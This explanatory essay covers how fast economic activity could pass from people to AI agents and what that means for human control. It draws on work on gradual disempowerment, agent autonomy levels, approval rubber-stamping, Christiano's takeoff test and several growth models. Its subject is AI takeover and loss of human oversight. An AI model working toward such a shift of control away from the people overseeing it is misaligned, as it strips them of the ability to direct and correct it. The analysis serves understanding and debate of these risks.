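# How fast economic activity could pass from people to AI, and what that means for human control

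## What it means for AI to run economic activity

For decades businesses have used computers to do sums, keep records and steer machinery, while people decided what to sell, what to charge and whom to employ. AI agents, programs that use a large language model to carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can now make some of those decisions. Some researchers expect economic work and business decisions to pass to AI over decades, while others expect most of the change within a few years. They also disagree about whether people would still direct the economy afterwards. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose this control little by little, with no single moment of takeover.

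### From a tool to an AI-only firm

A wholesaler that sells cleaning supplies to hotels and offices might have an owner, a manager, a buyer and a dozen warehouse workers. People there set prices, order stock and occasionally hire. Each of these tasks follows a decision loop: gather information, choose, act and check the result. The buyer looks at what has sold, chooses a quantity, sends the order, and finds out a month later whether the shelves ran empty.

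At first, a wholesaler uses AI as a tool. The buyer asks it to forecast next month's sales of floor cleaner, reads the answer and orders what she thinks is right. Later, the firm connects the AI to its stock records and supplier accounts, and the AI drafts every order for her to approve. Then the owner lets the AI act without approval. It orders stock, changes prices and chooses among job applicants, and people learn what it did from a weekly summary. Once AI makes most everyday decisions, the wholesaler is an AI-run organisation, even though a dozen people still lift boxes and a human owner still approves a large loan or a second warehouse. If robots take over the lifting and the last employees leave, it becomes an AI-only organisation, which has no human workers or managers but may still have a human owner.

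*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes much the same progression in terms of the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can read the activity log but can intervene only with an emergency off-switch. The paper treats the level of autonomy as a choice by whoever builds the agent, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job such as reordering bin bags.

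Approval is the least stable of these arrangements. Feng, McDonald and Zhang worry about rubber-stamping, where users stop paying attention and approve whatever comes. If the wholesaler's AI proposes 400 orders and price changes a day, a manager who does nothing else for eight hours has 72 seconds for each. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) applies an older literature on decision rights to AI. That literature includes Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. A manager who approves every proposal keeps her formal authority but has lost most of her real authority.

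*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) offers a reason why owners might move from AI-run to AI-only companies. Owners give managers discretion because nobody can write down in advance what to do in every case. Where a computer can work out the answer, that discretion is worth less, and the owner can put detailed instructions into the company's charter or a contract instead. The owner could also give a machine the general oversight that one would expect a human manager to keep. The argument applies only to "certain domains", and only "eventually". A wholesaler with 3,000 standard products and steady customers looks like a fair candidate, unless its sales depend on its salespeople's friendships with hotel managers.

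### Doing the work and having the authority

The wholesaler's story involves two changes, automation and delegation. Automation means a machine does a task that a person used to do. Delegation means a person or firm gives an AI system authority to decide and act without getting each decision approved. The two often happen together, so it is easy to take one as evidence of the other.

Automation can happen without delegation. For example, the AI might forecast sales, compare suppliers and write the orders, while the buyer reads and approves or rejects each one. The AI then does nearly all her old work, but she keeps her authority. Deciding is itself a task, so an AI that takes over a person's decisions automates at least that part of the person's work. But delegation can happen without automation when the AI makes decisions that nobody made before. If the owner lets the AI reprice all 3,000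 products every hour, which no employee ever did, the AI gains authority over prices without taking over any employee's task. In a mixed case, an AI that assigns shifts and picking routes to a human warehouse crew replaces one scheduler but directs a dozen people whose own work has not been automated.

Engineers who study people and machines have long treated these separately. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) describes how Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. It also cites Ben Shneiderman's argument that a high level of automation can coexist with a high level of human control. The wholesaler could fully automate three of the four functions and leave the selection to the buyer. Verification, or checking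 that the AI's work is correct and does what the firm intended, is a separate job that the firm must also assign.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), a paper on supply chains, makes a slightly different distinction, between an agent's "authority", meaning the decisions it may make, and its "autonomy", meaning how independently it makes them in practice. In stock replenishment, for example, people set limits and supervise, and the agent plans and orders within those limits. The paper also tests whether autonomy lowers costs, using a simulation of the beer distribution game, in which each firm along a supply chain orders from the next. The link between autonomy and cost was weak. Firms nearer the factory gained from more autonomous agents, while firms nearer the customer lost. One simulated game is thin evidence about real wholesalers, but it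 is a reason not to assume that more autonomy always saves money.

Many people seem to want automation without delegation. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before and gave each one nine of 45 scenarios, ranging from travel booking to personal finance. In their written answers, respondents often favoured letting AI do a substantial part of a task while a person kept oversight or the final say. They were thinking mostly about their own lives, and a firm with competitors and wages to pay may choose differently.

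### How people steer an economy

Human economic control is people's ability to direct what the economy produces and how it uses its resources. Nobody holds all of this control, and people exercise it in four roles.

As workers, people can refuse a job, strike, or move to an industry they approve of, and every firm must offer terms that some of them accept. As consumers, they decide which products sell. As owners, they choose a firm's aims, appoint its managers, and sell their shares if they dislike the results. As voters, they choose the governments that tax, regulate and spend. People in all four roles can affect the wholesaler, since its staff can leave, its customers can switch, its owner can close it, and a new law can ban one of its solvents.

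People influence the economy deliberately through strikes, boycotts and votes, but Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on an influence that nobody intends. Firms pay wages because they need human labour, people spend those wages on what they want, and the firms that supply it do well. The economy serves people largely because it cannot run without them. If AI replaced most workers, people would earn less in wages and lose much of their influence as consumers. Strikes would also lose their force, since employers could use AI instead. This argument is based on how markets work, and it is hard to test because no economy has ever run without human labour.

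A large part of the United States economy is at stake. Pay for work, known as the labour share, comes to about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Consumer spending comes to about 70%. These shares shouldn't be added together, because they count much of the same money. For example, a warehouse worker's wage counts as pay when the firm pays her and as consumer spending when she buys groceries.

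Kulveit and colleagues give both figures and call both stable, which slightly overstates how steady they have been. The labour series they use, *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis on FRED, fell from 60.6% in 2020 to 56.8% in 2023. A narrower measure, which excludes farms, government, non-profit bodies and households, fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, its lowest level since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Consumer spending was 67.9% of GDP in 2024, but FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product* shows it near 60% through most of the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, and at 48.4% in 1944, when wartime purchasing meant that people in government directed much more of the economy than usual and consumers much less.

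The labour share is a poor gauge of control. Most of the drop between 2020 and 2023 came before firms had true AI agents. The measure also counts wages the same way whether or not the people earning them make decisions, so the wholesaler could pass every decision to AI, keep its warehouse crew, and the labour share would barely change. A falling share doesn't by itself make people poor, either. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer (through shares, say, or state payments) but direct a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure their basic needs.

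### Three speeds

AI systems improve, firms adopt them, and authority passes to them at separate speeds, and any one of these changes can happen faster than the others.

AI can improve faster than businesses adopt it, and businesses can adopt it faster than they give it authority to make decisions. Suppose a better model comes out every few months. A wholesaler may carry on as before because its stock records sit in old software, two of its suppliers take orders only by telephone, and its contract for the present system has three years to run. A competitor might install the new model the week it appears and still have a person approve each order five years later.

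Authority can also shift while the other two stay the same. The approval step is a setting, so an owner who has used the same model for two years without seeing it place a bad order can switch the step off in an afternoon. Thousands of owners could do so in the same year, particularly if competitors who had already done it were undercutting them. At first they could switch it back on just as easily, but that gets harder once the buyer who knew the suppliers has retired and nobody has replaced her.

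"Fast" and "slow" can describe either progress in AI or the transfer of economic activity to it, so it needs to be clear which is meant. In a gradual transition, the transfer takes years or decades, and workers, firms and governments can adjust along the way. In a sudden transition, large parts of the economy pass to AI faster than people and institutions can adjust. Steady progress in AI could still lead to a sudden transition, because firms might keep their human approval steps for a decade and then all drop them at once. Rapid progress could lead to a gradual transition if adoption is slow.

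### Christiano's doubling test

Writers on AI risk often discuss the speed of "takeoff", AI's passage from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days, but it didn't specify what had to happen in that time. In February 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that people could check against data. Under his definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

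Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, since 1.19 to the fourth power is roughly 2. Doubling in one year means growth of 100%. Both rates are far above normal. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q3 2026 GDP Second Estimate* (2026), and at 0.5%, 2.5% and 2.2% in the three quarters before, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Growth over the whole year was therefore roughly 2.4%, a pace at which output doubles about every thirty years. Christiano's "slow" is slow only compared with the alternative. An economy that doubled in four years could easily change faster than courts, schools and tax systems could adapt, and would then count as a sudden transition in the sense above.

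History offers almost no cases of the fast kind. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, AI Impacts searched estimates of world output for doublings that were not preceded by another doubling over a period up to four times as long. It found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution is not one of them. Estimates for the Stone Age are very rough, so these two cases are weaker evidence than the many later centuries without one.

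The test has a weakness even as a measure of technology. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily but barely affect total output until it made up a large part of the economy. A simple calculation supports this, assuming that AI-driven activity starts at 1% of world output, everything else grows by 3% a year, and total output is set at 100 in the first year.

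| Year | Output if AI-driven activity triples yearly | Output if it quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 106 |
| 2 | 114 | 121 |
| 3 | 135 | 172 |
| 4 | 192 | 367 |
| 5 | 358 | 1,139 |
| 6 | 847 | 4,214 |

With tripling, the takeoff is slow because output more than doubles between years 1 and 5, before it first doubles in a single year, between years 5 and 6. With quadrupling, the takeoff is fast because output doubles between years 3 and 4 without having doubled over any earlier four-year period. AI-driven activity grows at a constant rate in both columns.

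The larger problem with the test is that output doesn't measure who has control. World output could grow by 19% a year with AI doing the work and people still approving every important decision. It could also grow at its usual 3% while most firms handed their pricing, purchasing and hiring to AI, and the test would not detect the change. Power has shifted before without a jump in world output. By 1700 European states had taken much of the Americas and dominated the main ocean trade routes, well over a century before growth in world output picked up sharply.

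## Growth models: how remaining human tasks slow the shift and feedback loops speed it

Economists' models of AI mostly forecast output and leave out who makes the decisions. But they do describe how tasks pass from people to machines, and two models from 2026 differ sharply on how fast this could happen. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) projects that US growth will rise from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075 if automation continues as it has since 1950. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI takes over software research, and growth becomes explosive within six years. In both models, new ideas drive growth and become harder to find over time. The results differ mostly because of their assumptions about which tasks machines can take over, and when.

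### When a firm replaces a worker with a machine

Jones and Tonetti treat production as a fixed list of tasks. Farmers have always had to till the soil, for instance, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Workers or machines can do any task, and the output of a task is a simple sum:

task output = (machine productivity × machines used) + (worker productivity × workers used)

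Both productivities differ from task to task. A firm picks whichever gives more output per dollar, so it switches a task from labour to capital once

machine productivity ÷ cost of a machine ≥ worker productivity ÷ wage.

Suppose a warehouse picker earns $25 an hour and picks 100 items an hour, or four per dollar. A robot that rents for $40 an hour has to pick 160 items an hour to match her, and the firm replaces her only if it picks more. Higher wages lower that threshold. If pickers' pay rose to $30 an hour, a robot that picked 134 items an hour would be cheaper per item.

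When the firm switches, the robot costs the same as the human picker, so the firm gains almost nothing at first. The gain comes as the robot improves. Five years later it may pick 250 items an hour, while a human would still pick about 100. In the model, automation matters because it moves tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

Jones and Tonetti's model treats management as a task like any other. When they had an AI system list the tasks of the car industry, they asked it to include management. In the model, every firm switches a task to a machine as soon as the machine is cheaper, whether the task is spot-welding or setting prices. There is no separate step in which an owner grants the machine authority. There is also no delay in adoption, so any past delays show up in the model as slower improvement in machines.

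### Why every task is essential

The model combines the tasks into total output with this formula, in which e is the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily more of one task makes up for less of another:

Y = Z × [a₁Y₁^((e−1)/e) + a₂Y₂^((e−1)/e) + …]^(e/(e−1))

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the outputs of individual tasks, a₁ and a₂ are their weights, and Z is general productivity. The exponents look forbidding, but at e = 0.5 both of them equal −1. With Z set to 1, the formula then becomes

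Y = 1 ÷ (a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + …).

For example, an economy might have two tasks, each with a weight of one half and an output of 10. Total output is then 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.05), or 10. If a machine makes the first task ten times as productive, total output rises to 1 ÷ (0.005 + 0.05), or about 18. Even if output of the first task becomes unlimited, total output rises only to 20, because the second task limits it. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first tenfold improvement. If the second task stopped, total output would fall to zero, however much of the first task the economy did.

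Economists call such tasks bottlenecks or weak links. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If the elasticity is below 1, every task is essential in this way. If it is 1 or above, unlimited output in one task would make total output unlimited, which is hard to believe of an economy that needs both software and food.

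Jones and Tonetti set e at 0.3. Nobody has measured e directly, so they rely on studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, which put that elasticity at about 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as an upper limit for e because firms in those studies could also move whole tasks from workers to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to swap.

They also point to computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but computers' share of income in US private business fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. A low elasticity predicts this, since the price of something falls steeply when it becomes very abundant. The fall is weaker evidence about AI, because in the model machines' share of income shrinks when they get better at the tasks they already do and grows when they take over new ones. Computers evidently got cheaper faster than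 they spread to new tasks, and a technology that spread to new tasks quickly could increase machines' share.

### A slow start and a fast finish

Suppose some tasks become unlimited while the inputs to all the others stay fixed. If those tasks earned a share s of all income beforehand, the model multiplies output by

(1 − s)^(−e/(1−e)).

At e = 0.5 this is just 1 ÷ (1 − s). The table gives the multiplier for several elasticities.

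| Share of income earned by tasks that become unlimited | e = 0.2 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.78 | 2.68 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 3.16 | 7.20 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by 2% or less at an elasticity of 0.5 or below. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that making all cognitive work unlimited, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by only 18% at an elasticity of 0.3. In a similar case in the published version of Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

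A country could automate most of its economy with modest gains and then get enormous gains from automating the last few tasks. At e = 0.5, output doubles each time the share of the economy that is still limited halves. It doubles when the first 50% becomes unlimited, and it doubles again when the unlimited share goes from 98% to 99%.

How abruptly growth speeds up at the end depends on how those last tasks are automated. If tasks worth 2% of the original economy become unlimited every year and e = 0.5, output grows by 2% in the first year, 4% in the 26th and 25% in the 46th, then doubles in the 49th. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, because output doubles over the four years from year 42 to year 46 before it first doubles in a single year. Most tax offices and pension funds would still find it fast.

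Now suppose that machines take over 2% of the *remaining* human tasks each year. Output then grows by 2% a year forever, and people always have some tasks left to do. This may help to explain why US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers. Much of the dispute over bottlenecks is about which of these two patterns AI will follow.

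The multipliers assume that inputs to the remaining tasks don't change, which makes them too low in at least one respect. When machines take over half the work, the people who did it can move to the other half. If they all moved, and were as good at the new work as the people already there, the remaining tasks would have twice as many workers, and output at e = 0.5 would quadruple instead of doubling. But a translator can't become an electrician in a month, so the speed of retraining would matter as much as the speed of the software.

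### What automation did to growth after 1950

Jones and Tonetti use the same model to ask how much past growth came from automation. They look at total factor productivity (TFP), the part of growth that additional workers and capital can't explain. In the model it has two components:

TFP growth = improvement common to all tasks + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − workers' rate of improvement)

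In US private business between 1950 and 2023, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.2% a year and capital earned 35% of income on average. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the common component was at most −0.1% a year, or about zero, and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. Multiplied by capital's 35% share, that 3.6-point gap accounts for roughly all of the TFP growth.

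They then freeze automation in 1950, so that machines keep improving at their actual pace but firms can use them only for tasks that machines already did that year. At least 87% of TFP growth disappears, because the automated tasks become cheap but the tasks still done by people limit output. Freezing automation in 1987 removes at least half of TFP growth in retail and in software, and a fifth in computer manufacturing.

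In the 1950 case, growth is lower by about one percentage point a year, roughly half of the usual 2% growth in income per person. That fits what Jones and Tonetti said in a February talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Asked how much economic growth automation had caused, they answered "around half".

The weakest part of this history is its measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each industry and estimate, decade by decade, how much of each task machines did. For private business, the estimate rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the minimum gap between machines and workers falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the data no longer show that automation mattered much. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key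 "weak link" in their results. The 87% figure also depends on the elasticity. It falls to 57% at e = 0.1 and exceeds 100% at e = 0.5, where productivity would have fallen without further automation.

### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, which produces ideas that make machines better. Better machines take over more tasks in both research and production, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. Two things slow it down: ideas get harder to find as they accumulate, and the remaining human tasks limit output.

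In one run of the model, AI continues the pattern of US private business since 1950, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points.

| | AI continues past patterns | Whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
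| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Outcome | Income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend | Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

These figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper. In the January draft, income in 2060 was 19% above trend. In May, Jones presented slides that put it at 15% and raised growth in the faster case to 13% by 2040. The general result is the same in all three versions. The model produces "infinite income" because its equations contain no limits on land, energy or raw materials, so the date it gives for this is best read as the point where the model stops being a usable forecast.

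The faster case starts with growth of 4.2%, well above the US economy's roughly 2.4% over the past year. It assumes that machines everywhere have already begun to improve the way computers do. An economy that still had to reach that point would presumably see explosive growth later.

Each simulation has three versions of the very long run. In one, machines eventually do everything, capital's share of income rises to 100%, and growth explodes. In another, people must always do 3% of tasks. Capital's share then falls to zero because everything machines make is nearly free, and growth slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which workers improve. In the middle version, the human share of tasks approaches zero but never reaches it, and capital's share stays a little above a third.

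These outcomes are opposites for human economic control, because people earn almost nothing from work in the first and almost everything in the second. If past patterns hold, however, the three paths of income are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so people would get very little warning from growth statistics about which outcome they were heading for.

Whether growth explodes in the middle version depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi). It measures how strongly the flywheel feeds itself. Below 1, growth settles at a steady rate, and above 1 it accelerates without limit. They approximate it from data as

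Φ ≈ [workers' rate of improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − e)] ÷ growth of output.

The automation rate is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Φ is about 1 at the 1.7% rate for private business and about 2 at the 4% rate for computers. A lower elasticity reduces Φ, which is how weak links "tame" the explosion.

The paper's more exact figure for Φ in private business is 0.95, but small changes to it or its assumptions greatly change the result. In the model, a Φ of 0.95 eventually leads to growth of 19% a year, or a doubling every four years, while 0.90 would lead to 9%. The 0.95 also assumes that capital's long-run share is 36%. The paper's own formula and listed parameter values give a share of 41%, which would put Φ at about 1.13, past the threshold for explosive growth. So even the slow simulation can't rule out an eventual explosion, though it suggests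 that one would take a very long time to arrive, because an economy so close to the threshold accelerates slowly.

### How research can feed on itself

Davidson and colleagues use what they call an innovation network, a model that divides research into sectors that help one another. For instance, better AI software can speed up chip design, and better chips let AI developers run more software experiments. The model has two feedback loops.

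In the technological loop, once AI can do research, an advance in one sector makes research more productive there and in other sectors, which leads to further advances. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and some of the extra output funds more research. Ideas tend to become harder to find, which works against both loops. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome this.

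Two feedback loops that would each fade out alone can together produce explosive growth, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI software becomes twice as good, and that this speeds up software research enough to bring another 0.7 of a doubling, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That brings another 0.49, and the rounds keep shrinking until the total levels off at about 3.3 doublings. Now suppose the economic loop adds another 0.4 of a doubling for each doubling, because richer companies buy more chips. Each round is then 1.1 times as large as the one before, so the process doesn't end.

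Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI fully automates software research and machines take over a further 5% of tasks in other sectors. With numbers based on recent trends in AI progress, the model reaches a singularity, a point at which growth becomes infinite, within six years. They call the simulation simple, and it starts from the large assumption that AI can already do all software research. The six years count from that point, so dating the singularity would require a separate estimate of when AI will get there.

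Davidson and colleagues' result differs sharply from Jones and Tonetti's calculation that unlimited software would make the economy no more than 2% richer, because the two measure different things. The 2% reflects what people now pay for software as a product. In Davidson and colleagues' model, software is also used to make discoveries, including discoveries about software, and current prices are a poor guide to its value for that purpose.

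### The assumptions behind the two results

Jones and Tonetti's model also has a feedback loop from ideas to output to research, but the two papers differ in several other modeling choices.

| | Jones and Tonetti | Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How tasks pass to machines | Gradually, as machines become cheaper than workers | By assumption: all of software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere |
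| Ideas | One stock of ideas improves machines at every task | Separate research sectors speed one another up |
| Source of the numbers | US industries, mostly since 1950 or 1987 | Recent trends in AI progress |
| Remaining human tasks | Hold growth back until machines can do nearly all of them | Don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough |

The first row probably matters most. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode once machines have taken over the last weak links, and Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter if automation is slow. Both models would give very fast growth if AI took over nearly every task within ten years. If it took over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, a model with a low elasticity would give growth close to that of the past century.

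The choice of data has the same effect. A series from 1950 to 2023 includes almost none of the period in which language models could do office work. Trends in AI progress cover that period, but they describe one industry during an investment boom, and the rest of the economy may not follow it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide among experts, who disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and much less about how soon it would arrive.

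### Whether the last human tasks will hold

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey accepts Jones and Tonetti's history but doubts that their model can capture AI. Coey was responding to the January draft, which projected only that output would be 4% higher by 2040. The March version includes a simulation based on the computer industry, which answers part of the complaint by letting machines improve much faster. But the simulation keeps the model's structure, and most of Coey's objections are to that structure.

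In the model, each new idea improves machines across the board, with no effort aimed at bottlenecks. This seems a serious gap, because companies have strong reasons to aim at them. Jones points out that weak links are scarce and therefore earn high returns. In the version where people always do 3% of tasks, those people end up with nearly all income, so anyone who built a machine to do their work would make a fortune. But the prospect of high returns doesn't guarantee an invention. Hospitals and families have long had reason to want cheaper night-time care for people with dementia, and they still rely mostly on people to provide it.

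Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", AI systems that firms could multiply much faster than a human workforce grows. The output of a task would then be the sum of contributions from machines, people and digital workers. This would change less than it seems to, because in Jones and Tonetti's model machines can already replace people completely in any task where they are cheap enough, and growth is slow because the machines are poor at the last tasks. Digital workers would speed growth up a lot only if they were good at those tasks or could learn them quickly.

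The objection about research has the clearest effect on the numbers. Jones and Tonetti assume that ideas get harder to find at the rate earlier growth studies suggest. Coey argues that AI could change this by helping scientists find and combine earlier work and by directing them to better experiments. One parameter in the model, set at −2, governs how much harder ideas become to find. If AI raised it to −1 and nothing else changed, Φ for the private business case would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, well into the range where growth becomes explosive. Nobody yet has good estimates of how much AI has changed this parameter. Coey concedes that proposing such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

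A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor disputes Jones and Tonetti's list of tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for decades: helping a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. The blogger expects general-purpose robots to help AI outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires. He forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

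In his view the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human, because more machines can then be built to fill them. Energy and materials would still limit growth, but shortages of them would not create work for people. He also argues that the last tasks were slow to automate in the historical data because each machine did one job, and that AI that can transfer learning between tasks has broken this pattern. Much of his evidence comes from AI benchmarks, particularly the research group METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. Those tasks are mostly done on a computer. It is a large step from there to machines rewiring old houses by 2030, and he bases it on a few robotics results and his own judgement.

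The blogger also writes that some human tasks might resist automation, but they won't be ones needed to expand "Elon Musk's empire". This point may be more important for human control. In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential to the economy's single product, but a real economy makes many products. A company that builds robots, power plants and data centres, largely for other companies of the same kind, doesn't need kindergartens or football. That part of the economy could grow very fast while the part that serves people directly grew slowly, and the tasks that people kept would give them little control over the faster-growing part. This would be much like what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

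Jones warns that bottlenecks, or weak links, delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward. An economy needs improvement in nearly every task to become much richer, but damage to one essential task is enough to hurt it badly. In his example, a criminal uses an AI with superhuman programming ability to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. AI could therefore first do serious harm while the economy is still growing at its ordinary 2%.

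### How many researchers can work at once

The feedback loops also have a bottleneck, which is how much adding researchers can speed up research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (published by the research group Epoch AI), Trammell (2026) argues that growth models make research too easy to speed up. The models usually allow for diminishing returns, so that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, but they set no limit on how fast research could go with enough researchers.

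Trammell asks the reader to imagine trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the project, they can't do it in ten minutes, because somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it before the next round can start. Two teams may also write the same blueprint, and the second copy adds nothing, whereas a second identical loaf of bread is worth as much as the first.

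AI research has the same problem in two forms. First, some computations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but each experiment still takes as long as its longest chain of steps. Second, a million AI researchers would have to divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine what they found. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology", and gives Anthropic's tools for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example. In his model, either the number of researchers or the parallelization technology limits useful research effort, whichever is scarcer.

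Suppose a laboratory's AI workforce doubles every three months, while the number of AI researchers it can use at once doubles once a year. After two years it has 256 times as many researchers as at the start, but if it could just keep them all busy at first, it can now use only four times as many. What happens next depends on how quickly coordination improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the explosion goes ahead as in the usual models.
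- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology as a whole, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to support steady growth, automating research makes growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

This matters for the six-year result. According to Trammell, none of the models economists and AI forecasters have used so far includes such a ceiling, and past data can't show where it is, because until now the world has usually been short of researchers. He still thinks automated research would probably lead to an explosion. AIs doing research can start with the same knowledge and share results instantly, which could bring a large one-time gain in coordination. They could become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and they would be unlikely to leave and found a competitor. For now, though, copies of a model tend to make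 the same mistakes, so a hundred copies may add less than a hundred different people would.

The size of the effect is unknown, and Trammell says it has barely been studied. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Researchers could then see how many agents can work on the problem before they start duplicating one another's work, and how much that number rises with better coordination tools.

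## Wages and jobs in a gradual and a sudden transition

In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, machines eventually do everything and people earn almost nothing from work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models a similar end point, but people go on earning wages. Their share of national income shrinks towards zero, yet total wages never fall below their level in an economy without AI. How smoothly wages change during the transition depends on whether a shortage of computers or a lack of working methods holds AI back.

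### People and computers as rivals

In Restrepo's model, people or computers can do any kind of work, and their contributions simply add up:

work done = hours of human work + (compute used ÷ compute needed to replicate an hour)

Compute is the computing capacity available to run AI systems. If it takes 5 units of compute to replicate an hour of bookkeeping, 100 units can replicate 20 hours. Doubling every kind of work doubles total output, which economists call constant returns to scale.

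Restrepo assumes that compute grows without limit and that developers eventually achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as a known method of replicating every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, though that amount may cost far more than the work is worth. He includes physical work, which AI would do through machines, and work that depends on human warmth. He argues that, with enough compute, a therapy system that never got tired and knew its patient perfectly might make up for the missing human touch.

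He calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless the amount of that work, or the value of an extra hour of it, also grows without limit. He lists producing energy, delivering goods, advancing science and making decisions among the likely bottlenecks. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Hospitality, literature, customer support and the work of judges and academic economists may be supplementary.

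These lists are only illustrations, but which list decision making belongs on matters for human control. If it is a bottleneck, AI takes over business decisions for the same reason it takes over power generation. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, delegating decisions to AI is not a separate step.

### Why AI takes over the bottlenecks

Suppose people keep repairing the power grid while AI does all the other bottleneck work. As compute grows, everything expands except repairs, so an extra hour of repair becomes more valuable each year. If replicating that hour takes 1,000 units of compute, and each unit earns 10 cents elsewhere, firms will use AI for repairs once an hour of repair is worth more than $100. Because repairs are a bottleneck, their value must eventually pass that threshold, however high it is.

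David Ricardo's theory of trade might suggest that AI will specialise and leave people some of the bottlenecks, because two countries can gain by specialising in what each does relatively well, even if one is better at everything. Restrepo replies that the economy would then become lopsided, with AI's output growing while people's stayed fixed. A large enough country produces both goods in Ricardo's theory too. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, adds that comparative advantage implies people will have some kind of job, but not that they can live on the wage.

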